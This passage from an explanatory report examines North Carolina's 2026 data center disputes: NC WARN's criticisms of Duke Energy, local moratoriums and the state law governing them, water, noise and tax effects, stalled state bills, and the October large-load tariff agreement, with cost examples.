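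The letter also accused Duke of "criminal corporate behavior" but named no law that the company had broken. It described a regulated monopoly looking for new customers. Legislators could forbid that, but the letter did not show that it was already a crime.

### Whether recruiting shows that the plants are unnecessary

Warren said in a statement that the case for Duke's expansion was "dead" because Duke had recruited the customers who would use the power. About a week later, NC WARN called data center hype "the sole justification" for the gas and nuclear plants. Bowman's answer about population growth contradicts the word "sole". The larger problem is that a data center Duke recruited uses as much electricity as one that chose North Carolina unprompted, and Duke must supply both.

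By recruiting data centers, Duke helped create some of the demand it now says it must meet, and the state might avoid some of that demand by making Duke stop. How much it could avoid depends on how many data centers would have come anyway. NC WARN told Stein that most developers would not be targeting North Carolina without Duke's recruiting and the state's financial incentives, but it gave no estimate to support this.

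NC WARN also argued that Duke has exaggerated future demand for years. That is a better reason to doubt the plants, but it is in tension with the complaint about recruiting, because the more data centers Duke signs, the more of its forecast demand will arrive. Both complaints can be right if Duke recruits successfully but still plans for more customers than it will get. In 2025, for example, nine projects totaling 540 megawatts had signed service agreements with Duke in the Carolinas, while 22 projects totaling 4,669 megawatts had signed only letters of intent, Utility Dive reported. Duke responded that a stringent regulatory process ensures its investments rest on sound forecasts. Jackson took a position between the two, saying Duke should plan for likely customers but not uncertain ones, according to his department, NCDOJ.

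The letter overstated its case by claiming that electricity use has fallen over the long term. The North Carolina Governor's Office reported that statewide demand rose 7% over two decades, and UNC Media Hub's *North Carolina's data center boom is reshaping the state's energy environment* reported that energy use in the Carolinas grew about 10 billion kilowatt-hours in 15 years. Such slow growth in a fast-growing state does suggest that each customer was using less, and it is a fair reason to question forecasts of a sharp rise.

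In written testimony, the Public Staff found that Duke's forecast was probably too high and its cost estimates for combined-cycle plants too low. It advised the Commission to leave two combined-cycle units and two gas turbines off the near-term list. Duke had written agreements into its contracts under which data centers cut their power use when the grid is under strain, but left them out of its model. When the Public Staff included these agreements in its own modeling, it found that Duke could build gas plants later and save customers more than $1 billion over ten years.

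That argument assumes data centers are coming and concerns how many plants they require, and when. The Commission considered a similar question in September 2026, when it refused Duke permission for a gas turbine project because of its "staggering" cost and uncertain need. *North Carolina regulators deny Duke Energy gas turbine request over 'staggering' cost* (DiGangi, 2026) reported the Commission's finding that Duke had not established how far the project was meant to serve data centers. This one refusal does not disprove NC WARN's charge that the Commission has traditionally favored Duke.

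The Commission's November order still included new combined-cycle gas plants, with about the capacity of two of the five units that Duke had proposed.

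## Local moratoriums, state bills and industry advertising in summer 2026

While NC WARN was asking Governor Stein for a statewide moratorium, cities and counties were adopting their own. Charlotte, the state's largest city, adopted one on 8 June 2026, the day before the Utilities Commission opened its hearing on Duke's plan. *Data center moratorium fever grows across North Carolina* (Thomae, 2026) reports that at least 93 data centers were operating in the state by then, and that companies had announced more than 20 new projects since the start of 2025.

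### How many local governments adopted moratoriums

In February, Axios (2026) reported that Chatham County, Gates County and the town of Canton had recently passed 12-month moratoriums on data centers. By the end of April, *North Carolina Moratoria* (2026), an online tracker, listed 13 measures in force, including Clay County's permanent ban on commercial data centers that draw 2 megawatts or more.

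Later counts come from two news outlets. The industry blog TradesmenUp relayed figures from the newspaper North State Journal. WFAE's *Mooresville approves 12-month moratorium on new data center projects* (2026) cited the Charlotte television station WJZY.

| Date in 2026 | Local governments | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| End of April | 12 with moratoriums, one with a permanent ban | *North Carolina Moratoria* |
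| Early August | 11 counties and 17 municipalities | North State Journal, relayed by TradesmenUp |
| Early September | 14 counties and 20 municipalities | North State Journal, relayed by TradesmenUp |
| 3 November | 57, including Mooresville | WJZY, cited by WFAE |

Part of the increase from 34 to 57 may be due to different sources making the two counts. The November figure includes every local government that had adopted a moratorium, and some of the early moratoriums were short. Brevard's was due to last 90 days from March, and Hillsborough's two months. So the number in force in November was probably lower than 57.

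Most of North Carolina's 100 counties and more than 500 cities and towns had not acted, but the two largest cities, Charlotte and Raleigh, had joined the list. Cary, a large Raleigh suburb, adopted an 18-month pause in late August, WFAE reported.

### Charlotte's pause

Two planned data centers in east Charlotte prompted the city's vote. American Tower Corporation, a Boston company, was already building one of them. The local branch of the Party for Socialism and Liberation knocked on doors nearby and started a petition. Dana Alhasan, a member, told Thomae that many residents had not heard of the project.

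Charlotte's city council voted unanimously for a 150-day moratorium, lasting until 5 November. Council member Dimple Ajmera said the question was "whether Charlotte has the right policy framework", rather than whether data centers were good or bad.

According to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the pause meant that the city stopped accepting applications for new data centers, which its zoning code defines broadly enough to include telephone switching systems as well as server farms. Existing data centers could keep running, and developers could go ahead with any project if the city had approved it or they had filed a complete application before 8 June. The two east Charlotte projects that had provoked the campaign were far enough along to continue.

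Staff from the city and Mecklenburg County spent the summer studying infrastructure, noise and other environmental effects. In late October the council voted unanimously to extend the pause until 18 October 2027, according to Turner (2026), in *Charlotte extends its data center moratorium for 11 months*. Council member Kimberly Owens said the city had no other option.

### What state law allows

Cities and counties get their power to pause development from General Statute 160D-107. North Carolina General Assembly's *§ 160D-107. Moratoria* lets them halt any development approval for a time, except to write new rules for housing. The ordinance must state:

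- what problem makes the pause necessary, which alternatives the local government considered and why they would not have been enough;
- which approvals will stop, and how stopping them will help;
- when the pause will end, and why it needs to last that long;
- what the local government will do in the meantime, and on what schedule.

A pause of 60 days or less requires a public hearing with a week's notice. A longer pause must follow the notice and hearing process for zoning changes.

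The statute sets no maximum length for a moratorium, but the duration must be reasonable and no longer than the local government needs to resolve the problem it has named. Frank Lay, an attorney and Clyde's mayor pro tem, told residents that case law and legislative guidance limit a moratorium to roughly a year, according to *North Carolina Moratoria*. If Lay is right, Cary's 18-month moratorium and Charlotte's total of more than 16 months are open to challenge. To extend a moratorium, a local government must have taken all the reasonable steps it promised and point to new facts or conditions that justify more time.

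Unless there is an imminent threat to health or safety, a moratorium does not apply to a project that has a valid building permit, an approved site plan that locks in the existing rules, or a special use permit application that officials have accepted as complete. It also doesn't apply if the developer has spent substantial sums in good faith relying on an earlier approval. A developer who filed another kind of complete application before the moratorium may have to wait, but can then choose to have it judged under the old rules.

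Anyone harmed by a moratorium can ask a court to block it, and the courts must give the case priority. The prospect of such lawsuits has discouraged some local governments. Forsyth County's proposed moratorium failed after the county attorney warned of legal challenges, according to *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns* (Laissle, 2026).

A 2024 state law generally prevents local governments from "down-zoning" land, which includes removing uses that its zoning already permits, unless the owner agrees. Axios reported that many local officials say this keeps them from excluding data centers. Where the zoning already allows a data center, a moratorium may therefore only delay it.

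### Chatham County and the 750-megawatt project

Chatham, a largely rural county west of Raleigh, adopted its 12-month moratorium on 11 February 2026. The tracker links the vote to interest in building a large data center at Triangle Innovation West (TIP West), an industrial site in Moncure. The moratorium covers data centers, data processing and cryptocurrency mining where the county controls planning. It ends in February 2027, or earlier if the county adopts new zoning rules. Chatham County's *Data Center Moratorium* says the county wanted time to study water, energy, noise and pollution before permitting any project.

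The site's owner, ECO TIP West, sued on 23 April. Its *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company had spent more than $11 million on a data center of about 750 megawatts, which would include cryptocurrency mining. Running around the clock, the data center would use as much electricity as roughly 550,000 households.

The complaint describes a site that officials had promoted for years. The county rezoned the land in 2018 to attract heavy industry, and the state certified it as ready for development. Duke studied the project in January 2025 and concluded that Duke had enough power for it, which the utility expected to supply between 2028 and 2030. In September 2025 Duke asked the company to get confirmation from the county that the zoning allowed a data center. On 29 October the company's lawyer told the county that the project would lose its place in Duke's queue without a letter by 5:30 that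 afternoon. County planners issued a zoning interpretation that day and confirmed the next day that the data center needed no special permit with public water and sewer service.

ECO TIP argued that this interpretation was a development approval and that the money it had spent therefore exempted the project. The company had been spending since 2022, which weakens the argument because it could not have relied on a letter it received in October 2025 when it made the earlier expenditures. But it also cited other county and state permits it had obtained over several years.

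A state judge sided with the company, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*. The moratorium still appears to apply to other developers, since WFAE lists it as running until February 2027. As in Charlotte, the project that prompted the moratorium was exempt from it. One trial judge's decision does not bind courts elsewhere, but it gives other developers a reason to get approvals early.

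### Water

Many data centers cool their servers by evaporating water, which does not return to the river or sewer. Watauga County's planning director, Jason Walker, told commissioners that a large data center uses 1.5 million gallons a day, the tracker reported. That equals the use of 5,000 households at 300 gallons a day each. Walker's figure is for large facilities in general and was not measured at a North Carolina site.

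That much water might be manageable for a big city but not for a small town. Mayor Mark Bell told Thomae that Hillsborough, which has just under 10,000 people, "could not support a hyperscale data center". In Chatham, however, ECO TIP West says the local water provider confirmed in writing that it could serve the project.

Durham County's nine-month moratorium exempts data centers smaller than 100,000 square feet. The Research Triangle Foundation, speaking for the 400 companies in Research Triangle Park, had asked commissioners to pass the ordinance as written. Haw River Assembly, a river protection group, objected in *Durham County Passes Data Center Moratorium, Keeps the 100,000 Square Foot Exemption* that water demand depends on megawatts, not floor area. The objection has some merit, because a small building full of AI servers can give off more heat than a large one full of older equipment.

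Jordan Kern and Benjamin Rachunok are leading a North Carolina State University study for the governor's energy task force on how data centers could affect rivers, reservoirs and wastewater systems. A July presentation to the North Carolina Energy Policy Task Force (2026) described the method but contained no results. The researchers planned to estimate how much water data centers of different sizes and cooling systems would use, then simulate their effects at plausible locations using weather records going back to 1928. They expected to finish their report in December 2026.

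The study will include the water that power plants use to generate electricity for data centers. A closed-loop system recirculates its coolant, so it uses less water on site but more electricity. This moves some of the water use to the power plant, possibly in another river basin. Kern and Rachunok planned to model today's grid and the historical climate, so their results will not cover Duke's proposed gas plants or a hotter future.

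### Noise and backup generators

Data center cooling fans run day and night, and residents near a proposed site in Rowan County told organizers that noise was one of their main worries. Much of North Carolina's experience with this kind of noise comes from cryptocurrency mines, which also run large numbers of computers. Cherokee, Henderson and several other western counties cited noise among their reasons for pausing such mines in 2023, according to the tracker. One mine in Cherokee County has since switched to AI work.

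The tracker's summaries of local ordinances list noise as a concern but give no sound measurements. Without measurements, it is hard to know whether a particular data center would disturb its neighbors, because that depends on the equipment, the distance and any barriers. Henderson County used its pause to write rules for cryptocurrency mines that require a special permit and set noise limits and minimum distances from neighbors. Similar rules could limit noise from data centers without a ban.

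Backup generators, which usually burn diesel, add nitrogen oxides and fine particles to the air. They normally run only for tests and power failures, but they may run more in Duke's territory because Duke's contracts let the utility cut a data center's supply for about 50 hours a year. A 100-megawatt data center that used its generators for all 50 hours would produce 5,000 megawatt-hours, less than 1% of its annual electricity use.

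The timing of the generators' emissions could matter more than the total. Some of Duke's shortages come on very hot afternoons, when nitrogen oxides form smog most readily, so the generators could run when the air is already at its worst. The effect on neighbors would depend on the generators' exhaust controls, and batteries could replace some of the generator use.

### Permanent jobs and local taxes

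Data centers create few permanent jobs for the size of the investment, though the industry promotes them as a source of jobs. Amazon promised at least 500 jobs at its $10 billion campus. At that ratio, CyrusOne's proposed $900 million data center in Lee County would employ about 45 people. Mary Maclean Asbill of the Southern Environmental Law Center told NC Newsline that communities wanted "proof of what are these great jobs you're talking about".

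The industry's case on taxes is stronger. Data centers bring in property tax but employ few people, so they add little to the cost of schools and other services. In parts of Nebraska, they generate more than 100 times as much property tax as the same land did as farmland, according to a primer by the Central Pines Regional Council (2026), a planning body for the Raleigh-Durham area, which cites a report published by NetChoice, a technology trade group. The ratio is so large partly because farmland generates little property tax. If farmland brought in $5 an acre each year, a hundredfold increase on a 400-acre site would yield $200,000 a year.

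The council also notes that the long-term benefit depends on how officials value the equipment. Servers lose value quickly, so the tax on them falls unless the company keeps replacing them. Local incentives, such as Richmond County's 20 years of grants to Amazon, reduce the benefit further.

Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition told Thomae that data centers generated more than $1.3 billion in state and local taxes in North Carolina in 2024. His figure presumably includes taxes paid by suppliers, builders and workers, which makes it a poor basis for estimating what one data center would pay a county. Property tax on the data centers themselves can't account for most of it. At a 1% tax rate, raising $1.3 billion would take $130 billion of property, or more than $160 million for each of the roughly 800 megawatts that the state's Commerce Department estimated were running. The department assumed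 that a new data center needs only $3.5 million to $5.3 million of tax-exempt purchases per megawatt.

### The two bills in the legislature

State lawmakers considered two bills in 2026 that would have set statewide rules for large data centers. Senate Bill 730, the Ratepayer Protection Act, applied to data centers with a demand of at least 100 megawatts. It would have required developers to assess noise and regulators to set water standards, Carolina Journal reported. The NC State researchers said it would have allowed only closed-loop cooling. Contracts with utilities would have had to include minimum payments and other terms to keep costs from shifting to households and small businesses. The Public Staff would have reviewed the contracts' confidentiality terms, according to a research summary for the North Carolina Energy Policy Task Force (2026).

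The House passed the bill and returned it to the Senate, where it stalled in the Rules Committee on 8 June. The bill would have addressed several local objections while letting companies keep building.

House Bill 1189 came closer to what NC WARN wanted. It would have stopped permits for data centers of at least 100 megawatts for two years while researchers studied their effects on the grid, water, utility rates, noise and nearby property values. NC WARN later petitioned for a two-year freeze as well, but on data centers of every size. The bill never got past the House Rules Committee.

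Lawmakers did repeal the electricity tax exemption, a change expected to raise $21.4 million for the state's General Fund in the 2026–27 fiscal year.

### The North Carolina Connects campaign

As opposition grew, an industry group called North Carolina Connects spent $367,272 on advertising in the state, according to NC Newsline. It ran billboards, television commercials and audio ads over about a month. It bought 747 ad spots, including 189 on Fox News and 90 on Spectrum News in Raleigh. By comparison, NC WARN spent $1.95 million on all its work in 2024.

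The ads promoted jobs and tax revenue for schools, hospitals and infrastructure, and answered complaints about energy and water. One commercial described data centers as "committed to paying their costs so North Carolina families don't". Whether the companies keep that promise depends largely on their contracts and the rates the Utilities Commission approves.

North Carolina Connects is an offshoot of America Connects, which began in 2024 as Virginia Connects and runs similar campaigns in other states. The three people named in its Virginia corporate filing all hold leadership positions at the Data Center Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and CyrusOne. Josh Levi, president of both organizations, told NC Newsline that the industry was using the campaign to explain how data centers operate, why they matter and how they use water and pay for energy. Asbill wished the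 companies would spend the money on communities' concerns instead.

In the Elon University poll from March, opponents of a data center in their own community outnumbered supporters by almost two to one, and about a third of North Carolinians took neither side, so the industry had many people to persuade. The poll does not show how many would support a statewide moratorium, because someone can oppose a data center nearby and still want the state to allow them elsewhere.

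### Whether local moratoriums change much

Jon Sanders of the John Locke Foundation, the free-market think tank that publishes Carolina Journal, doubts that local moratoriums will have much practical effect. A data center needs a large and reliable power supply, transmission lines, water and suitable land, and few places have all of them. Most places are therefore unlikely to attract a project, with or without a moratorium. In a suitable location, a moratorium may delay a project or push it into the next county, but the demand for data centers remains. Sanders would rather let large users build, bring or buy their own power.

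Clyde, Wendell and Hillsborough had received no applications for data centers when they adopted their moratoriums. Elsewhere, exemptions often protected developers who had already chosen a site. Rowan County's one-year moratorium exempts the 400-acre site where Edged Energy is preparing to build. Salisbury, the county seat, now allows data centers, with limits on their size, noise and water use. It changed its rules in June at the request of a developer planning a data center for Flexential. Lee County officials said that no moratorium could stop the data center project there, according to Sandhills News' *Lee County says moratorium can't stop data center* (2026).

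But developers do want to build in some of the places that have acted since June. Charlotte and Raleigh have the power lines, fiber-optic networks and customers that developers look for, and a long pause there could affect where companies build. Local opposition can also stop a project without a moratorium. In Apex, near Raleigh, a developer withdrew plans for a 190-acre campus on farmland amid concerns about noise, energy and water, and the town adopted its moratorium afterward. The Apex land was zoned residential, so the developer needed the town's cooperation in a way that ECO TIP, on industrial land, did not.

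A pause can also be useful when no project is waiting, because rules adopted after an application arrives may come too late to govern it. Kings Mountain's development code, written in 2021, did not define data centers or set standards for them, and developers had been making inquiries. The city paused permits for 182 days to write standards.

Business groups oppose moratoriums because they believe investors notice them. Gary Salamido, president of the North Carolina Chamber, told Carolina Journal that they "certainly send a message", and Diorio said they signal that an area is closed for business. Republican state representatives David Willis and Jeff McNeely warned that the jobs and tax revenue would go to Virginia or Georgia. If these critics are right, local moratoriums have more effect than Sanders expects. Some members of the governor's task force had heard that large technology companies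 were moving projects to Georgia, Texas and South Carolina, but the task force's research summary treats this as an open question and does not attribute the moves to moratoriums.

Projects can also move within the state. WFAE's list showed no moratorium in Johnston, Person or Franklin counties, all close to Raleigh or Durham. A statewide pause would prevent such moves, though companies could still leave North Carolina. On 28 October, local leaders and environmental activists in Chatham called for a statewide pause at a press conference. Organizers said theirs was the sixth county to do so (Taylor 2026, *Chatham County Leaders and Environmental Activists Call for Statewide Data Center Moratorium*). NC WARN announced its ads less than two weeks later.

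## The October 2026 agreement on what data centers pay for power

Duke has to start building for a large data center years before it uses any power. WSOC-TV's *Data center companies agree with Duke Energy and customer advocates* (2026) reported that the project may then open late, use less power than its developer asked for, or never open, and that the state's rules did not protect other customers from the cost. Duke, several technology companies and some customer advocates tried to fix this in an agreement filed with the Utilities Commission on 6 October 2026.

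Until then Duke had relied on the minimum bills, refundable advance payments and exit charges in its separate contracts with large customers. According to Adams and colleagues, Duke said in 2025 that it needed no new tariff but accepted that a change in circumstances might justify one. The contracts are confidential, so outsiders could not check whether their terms were strong enough.

In June 2026 the Public Staff proposed public rules to replace this arrangement, including minimum monthly bills, exit fees and a duty to cut power use for a set number of hours each year. The agency wrote that a large customer whose plans change "cannot simply walk away from the system", according to WFAE's *Consumer advocates push NC state regulators to create separate rates* (2026). Duke changed its position later that month. Canary Media's *Duke Energy proposes special rules for data centers in North Carolina*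 reported that the company had proposed a tariff under which large customers would pay a minimum bill for at least ten years, however little power they used.

### The July rate settlement

Duke Energy Carolinas, the larger of Duke's two subsidiaries in the state, had applied in November 2025 to raise its rates. The request included raising the return for shareholders from 10.1% to 10.95%. The company backed down after customers objected, according to WHQR's *Duke Energy Carolinas halves its rate hike request in new settlement* (2026), and on 17 July it settled for 9.8%. On the company's rate base of about $25.7 billion, the difference between 10.95% and 9.8% is worth about $157 million a year to customers, before income tax.

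The settlement also removed some of the equipment that connects large customers to the grid from the rate base. This helped reduce the rate base by $173.2 million, Port City Daily (2026) reported, so the connections may account for only part of that sum. The full amount is less than 0.7% of the total. Under the assumptions used earlier for an imaginary power plant, and excluding operating costs, assets of that value would cost customers about $20 million in the first year, or 40 cents a month for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. After the change, Duke could not simply add the cost of those connections to everyone's rates. The Public Staff asked for a similar exclusion in the separate Duke Energy Progress case, according to S&P Global.

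Signers of the settlement included the Public Staff, the North Carolina Sustainable Energy Association, Microsoft, Meta's subsidiary Andale, and two groups representing large electricity users. Microsoft is developing data centers in Catawba and Person counties, and Meta already runs one in Forest City. Attorney General Jeff Jackson refused to sign because residential rates would still rise by about 9.5%.

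The parties left the terms for data centers until later. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) noted that the settlement committed Duke and the Public Staff to submitting a large-load tariff by the end of September.

### The federal pledge

On 23 July, Duke joined the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a set of commitments sponsored by the federal administration. Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had already signed. The pledge commits companies to "build, bring, or buy" the new power supply they need and to pay the full cost of that supply and any new power lines. It also commits them to negotiate separate rates with utilities and state governments, and to pay for what they request whether or not they use it.

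WSOC-TV's *Duke Energy promises no rate hikes to cover data center costs* (2026) reported that Duke told its customers they would not have to pay more because of data centers. NCLCV's *Duke Energy Reduces Rate Request* pointed out that the pledge is voluntary and non-binding, so it could not guarantee that.

Stein and Jackson responded the same day. In the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Gov. Stein, AG Jackson Will Hold Duke Energy to New Federal Data* (2026), Jackson called on Duke to make the same promise to the Utilities Commission "in writing, where it can be enforced". Stein asked for a legally binding tariff that would charge data centers "their full freight" and a program letting them choose and pay for their own power supply. Jackson also wanted the Commission to put data centers and other large users in a separate rate class, at least in the Duke Energy Progress case.

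The pledge had some effect even though it wasn't legally binding. The Commission cited it when refusing Duke's gas turbine project in September, according to DiGangi. Duke had promised that data centers would pay for their own plants, so it could expect regulators to ask which plants they would pay for.

### The terms

The Commission published its own model tariff and invited comments rather than waiting for Duke to write the rules. The model would have created a separate class for large customers so that regulators could track the cost of serving them and set their rates accordingly. Duke and the technology companies responded with the 6 October agreement, which does not create a separate class.

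Much of what is known about the agreement's weaknesses comes from its critics. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) represented four of them: the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, Vote Solar, the North Carolina Justice Center and the North Carolina Housing Coalition. *Duke Energy proposal fails to hold data centers accountable* (Winckler) contains their response. NC WARN was not part of that group and published its own objections in *Duke Energy's Latest Lie* (Heilman, 2026).

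The Commission approved a revised tariff on 16 November (EconoTimes, *North Carolina Approves Duke Rate Hikes, Revises Data Center Tariff*, 2026).

| | Agreement of 6 October | Tariff approved on 16 November |
|---|---|---|
| Size of customer | 50 megawatts or more | Above 50 megawatts |
| Contract | Long-term | At least 15 years above 100 megawatts |
| Minimum bill | Yes | Based on 75% of the demand in the contract |
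| Power lines and other grid equipment | Letters of credit for upgrades, according to NC WARN | A contribution to equipment built for the customer, and letters of credit for transmission upgrades |
| Power plants | Left out, according to NC WARN | Security for a possible charge at the end of the contract |
| Leaving early | 25% of remaining costs, according to the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy | Charge for unneeded power plants still to be worked out |

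WSOC-TV compared 50 megawatts to the electricity use of the roughly 40,000 households in Concord. The Public Staff had wanted the rules to start at 25 megawatts, so the agreement leaves out some customers the agency had meant to cover. A 40-megawatt data center, for example, would stay on ordinary industrial terms, although it can still affect what Duke has to build.

The 75% minimum applies to the demand charge, the part of a large customer's bill that depends on the most power it draws at one time. A data center that contracts for 100 megawatts pays the charge on at least 75 megawatts, even if it never draws more than 50.

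### A 100-megawatt customer that leaves early

The example below follows an imaginary data center just above the 100-megawatt threshold that signs a 15-year contract and leaves after five years. It has already helped pay for the equipment Duke built only for its use, so the example covers the power plants and lines it shares with other customers.

The 15-year contract and the 75% minimum are the terms approved in November. The 25% exit payment is critics' figure for the October agreement, applied here to the minimum bills for the remaining years. The demand charge of $15 per kilowatt per month is an assumption. At full demand, the data center would pay $18 million a year, assumed here to equal Duke's yearly cost for the plants and lines. The minimum bill would be $13.5 million a year.

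| What the data center does | It pays over 15 years | Cost left over |
|---|---|---|
| Stays and uses all the power | $270 million | None |
| Stays but uses only half | $203 million | $68 million |
| Leaves after five years and pays nothing more | $90 million | $180 million |
| Leaves after five years and pays 25% of the remaining minimum bills | $124 million | $146 million |
| Leaves after five years and pays all the remaining minimum bills | $225 million | $45 million |

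Duke's other customers would pay most of the remainder, unless the Commission made shareholders absorb some of it or Duke found someone else to use the power. With a 25% payment, the departing data center would pay about $34 million, enough to cover Duke's costs for a little under two years. If another data center took its place within that time, nobody else would lose anything. That seems likely while developers are waiting in line for power.

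Many data centers could leave at once if the AI industry needs fewer of them than it expected. Duke would then have few potential replacements, and a payment that is enough when one data center leaves would be far too small. Eddy Moore of the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy called the 25% provision a "last-minute 'escape hatch'". His worry is reasonable because Duke's risk is concentrated in one industry, even if a single early departure would do little harm.

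Virginia's largest utility, Dominion, asks for more security than Duke. Latitude Media's *Duke Energy's light touch large load tariff could be a problem* compared Dominion's terms with those Duke first proposed. Dominion requires 14-year contracts and $1.5 million of collateral per megawatt, or $150 million for a 100-megawatt customer. That would cover all ten years of unpaid minimum bills in the example.

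The comparison is closer on minimum bills. Dominion charges customers for at least 85% of their contracted demand when billing for power lines, but only 60% when billing for power plants. Duke's minimum is 75% for both. Since plants are often the larger expense, Duke's minimum isn't obviously weaker than Dominion's.

### Whether the agreement leaves out new power plants

NC WARN's main objection was that the agreement "cleverly excludes billions in coming expenses for new power plants" and covers only grid equipment such as power lines and poles.

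NC WARN's criticism is partly overstated, because an industrial demand charge normally helps pay for power plants as well as lines, so a minimum bill keeps a data center contributing to both. But NC WARN is right that the protection for plants was weaker. The contract lasts 15 years, and a plant may run for 40. If Duke repays the cost of a plant in equal yearly amounts over those 40 years, customers still owe more than 60% of it when the contract ends.

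Even if every data center stays and pays its bills, new plants can raise costs for other customers. Duke's rates reflect the average cost of its whole system, including old plants that customers have largely paid off. Suppose the $1 billion plant in the earlier example has a capacity of 400 megawatts. A 100-megawatt share would cost about $29 million in the first year, before fuel and operating costs. The data center would pay a demand charge of $18 million, and the remaining $11 million would go into the rates that everyone pays.

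This gap would narrow as the plant aged, and it would be smaller if Duke could serve the data center partly from existing plants. Collateral and exit fees do not reduce it. To close it, the Commission would have to charge data centers for the cost of the new plants they require instead of the average cost. The federal pledge's language about companies "paying the full cost" of new supply describes much the same thing. A separate rate class would make such a charge easier to calculate, which is one reason the SELC's clients wanted one.

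The day it approved the tariff, the North Carolina Utilities Commission also cleared Duke to pursue about 3,840 megawatts of new gas plants. At the hypothetical plant's price of $2.5 million per megawatt, they would cost $9.6 billion, and at half that price $4.8 billion. NC WARN was therefore justified in talking about billions of dollars, although data centers are not the only reason for the plants.

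The November tariff partly meets the objection by requiring data centers to provide security for a "stranded-generation charge", a payment toward plants that Duke built for them and no longer needs. The amount of protection depends on a formula that the Commission has not yet chosen.

The SELC's clients also wanted a "clean transition tariff", under which a large customer could choose new clean power plants and pay for them itself. Moore said this would take the risk "completely off of other ratepayers". The tariff resembles the program that Stein asked for in July. The Commission put off the idea again in November, according to Canary Media's *North Carolina utility regulators punt on clean transition tariff*.

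### Whether data centers really pay upfront

Duke said developers would pay for grid upgrades in advance. NC WARN replied that developers would only supply letters of credit, which are promises from a bank to pay Duke if the developer doesn't. NC WARN argued that other customers would bear the cost of the upgrades unless a developer broke its contract.

A letter of credit differs from a payment because Duke still has to raise the money for the upgrade, and the cost can still go into the rate base. But it protects against a customer that disappears about as well as cash would, up to the amount it covers, because the bank has to pay even if the data center company is bankrupt. NC WARN also left out the bills that a data center pays while it remains a customer, which include a share of the cost of the grid.

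The word "only" is doubtful too. SELC's clients complained that the agreement did not require "nearly enough" in upfront payments, which suggests that it required some. Under the approved tariff, a data center must contribute to any equipment that Duke builds specifically for it. NC WARN itself accused Duke, in a headline, of rebating "upfront expenses" to technology companies, which implies that the companies had paid some. Duke's earlier contracts did include refundable advance payments, so a separate complaint about refunds is plausible.

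NC WARN's objection is strongest for upgrades to the wider transmission network, which serve a data center and many other customers. Dividing the cost of a new high-voltage line requires deciding how much of the need for it came from the data center. The Commission has not settled how to assign some of these costs.

Federal regulators approved separate transmission rules for large loads at Duke Energy Carolinas in October. One of the regulators, David Rosner, called the rules "meaningful, if imperfect, new protections" and said that consumer protections were inadequate across the country (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves Duke large load transmission rules despite cost-shift concerns*).

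### Whether Duke shut out interested parties

NC WARN's third complaint was that Duke negotiated the agreement within a rate case already under way, which NC WARN said "locked out many interested parties". NC WARN also said that Commission member Donald van der Vaart had called the process exclusive and not an "adequate vehicle" for such an important issue. He criticized the forum without endorsing NC WARN's view of the terms, and his criticism carries weight because he was one of the people who would have to rule on the agreement.

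Private negotiation is normal in rate cases, and the Commission can reject or change what the parties agree to. The Commission had also asked for comments on its model tariff before the agreement appeared. The SELC's clients, who were parties to the case and opposed the agreement, submitted two rounds of comments, so critics did have some part in the process.

But the timing did put outsiders at a disadvantage. Duke Energy Carolinas filed its rate case in November 2025, when Duke still maintained that no special tariff was necessary. A town or community group worried about data centers therefore had little reason to hire a lawyer and join a general rate case. By the time Duke proposed a tariff, in late June, the case was seven months old. According to the SELC's clients, the public also had no chance to comment on the agreement after it appeared.

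NC WARN also accused Duke of presenting the agreement as a "done deal" when the Commission still had to rule on it. The Commission revised the terms five weeks later.

### Praise from the attorney general, and Duke's answer

Jackson was much more positive. He called the tariff a "massive step forward", Turner reported on 14 October (*NC Attorney General Jackson calls Duke Energy's data center tariff 'massive step forward'*, 2026). That is a fair description compared with confidential contracts that Duke could vary from one customer to the next. But the agreement fell short of what Jackson had asked for in July, when he wanted data centers to pay for new power plants and urged the Commission to give them their own rate class.

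The environmental groups criticized the agreement less harshly than NC WARN did. Turner (2026), in *Duke Energy comes to an agreement on long-sought large load tariff*, reported that they thought the agreement fell short on some key points. Nick Jimenez, a senior attorney at the SELC, said that Duke and the technology companies had once opposed any such tariff and were now proposing one with "many of the right protections", but that those protections were "far too lenient". He wanted the Commission to strengthen the tariff, while NC WARN wanted Stein to freeze data center development.

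In response to critics, Duke says the terms are meant to protect existing customers from the costs of serving large new ones. Its spokesman Bill Norton told WSOC-TV that the rules were meant to keep others from paying for a project that never arrives. The minimum bills and long contracts reduce that risk considerably, but they do less to address the complaint that Duke's system will become more expensive for everyone as it grows.

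### Where approval stands in December 2026

The Commission has approved the tariff, and Duke expects its new rates to take effect on 1 January 2027. Two important parts are unfinished: how to assign some transmission costs and how to calculate the stranded-generation charge. In *Duke Energy's N.C. Customers to See Rate Increase*, a statement from the SELC and its clients, Rawe says the Commission has sent the question of whether data centers will pay their fair share of grid and power plant costs to a stakeholder process. The SELC and its clients welcomed a data center tariff but objected that this one covers only some large customers, and they disapproved of the orders as a whole.

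Household bills will go up in the meantime. Duke estimates that a Duke Energy Carolinas household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month will pay $6.53 more a month in 2027 and another $4.66 in 2028. For Duke Energy Progress, the increases are $9.62 and $5.89. Some poorer households face a larger increase because a bill assistance program is likely to end. Claire Williamson of the North Carolina Justice Center said that bills for 87,000 customers would rise by $52 on 1 January unless Duke asked to extend the program.

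WSOC-TV's *Data centers help ease Duke Energy's rate increase on residential customers* (2026) reported that the increase was half what Duke had first requested, and that regulators hoped the new rules would make data centers cover a large part of rising costs. The tariff probably had little to do with the smaller increase for Duke Energy Carolinas, which had already halved its request in July, before anyone had agreed on terms for data centers. Any benefit from the tariff will come as new data centers open and begin paying under it.

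How much the October agreement helps depends partly on which customers it applies to. On 5 November, Duke said it had signed agreements with customers for 7,800 megawatts of a 15,400-megawatt late-stage pipeline, which includes factories and presumably covers all of Duke's states. Customers with about half of that demand had therefore already signed when the Commission approved the tariff. The others must decide whether to sign without knowing what they might owe for power plants if they leave.

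## The governor's study of electricity demand and cost

Contract terms limit what other customers lose when an expected data center doesn't open. The potential loss depends on how many data centers Duke builds for and how many open. Governor Stein's office hired Energy Futures Group, a consulting firm, to model Duke's system through 2050 for the energy task force he had created the year before. *North Carolina Power Pathways*, the firm's report, came out in October 2026.

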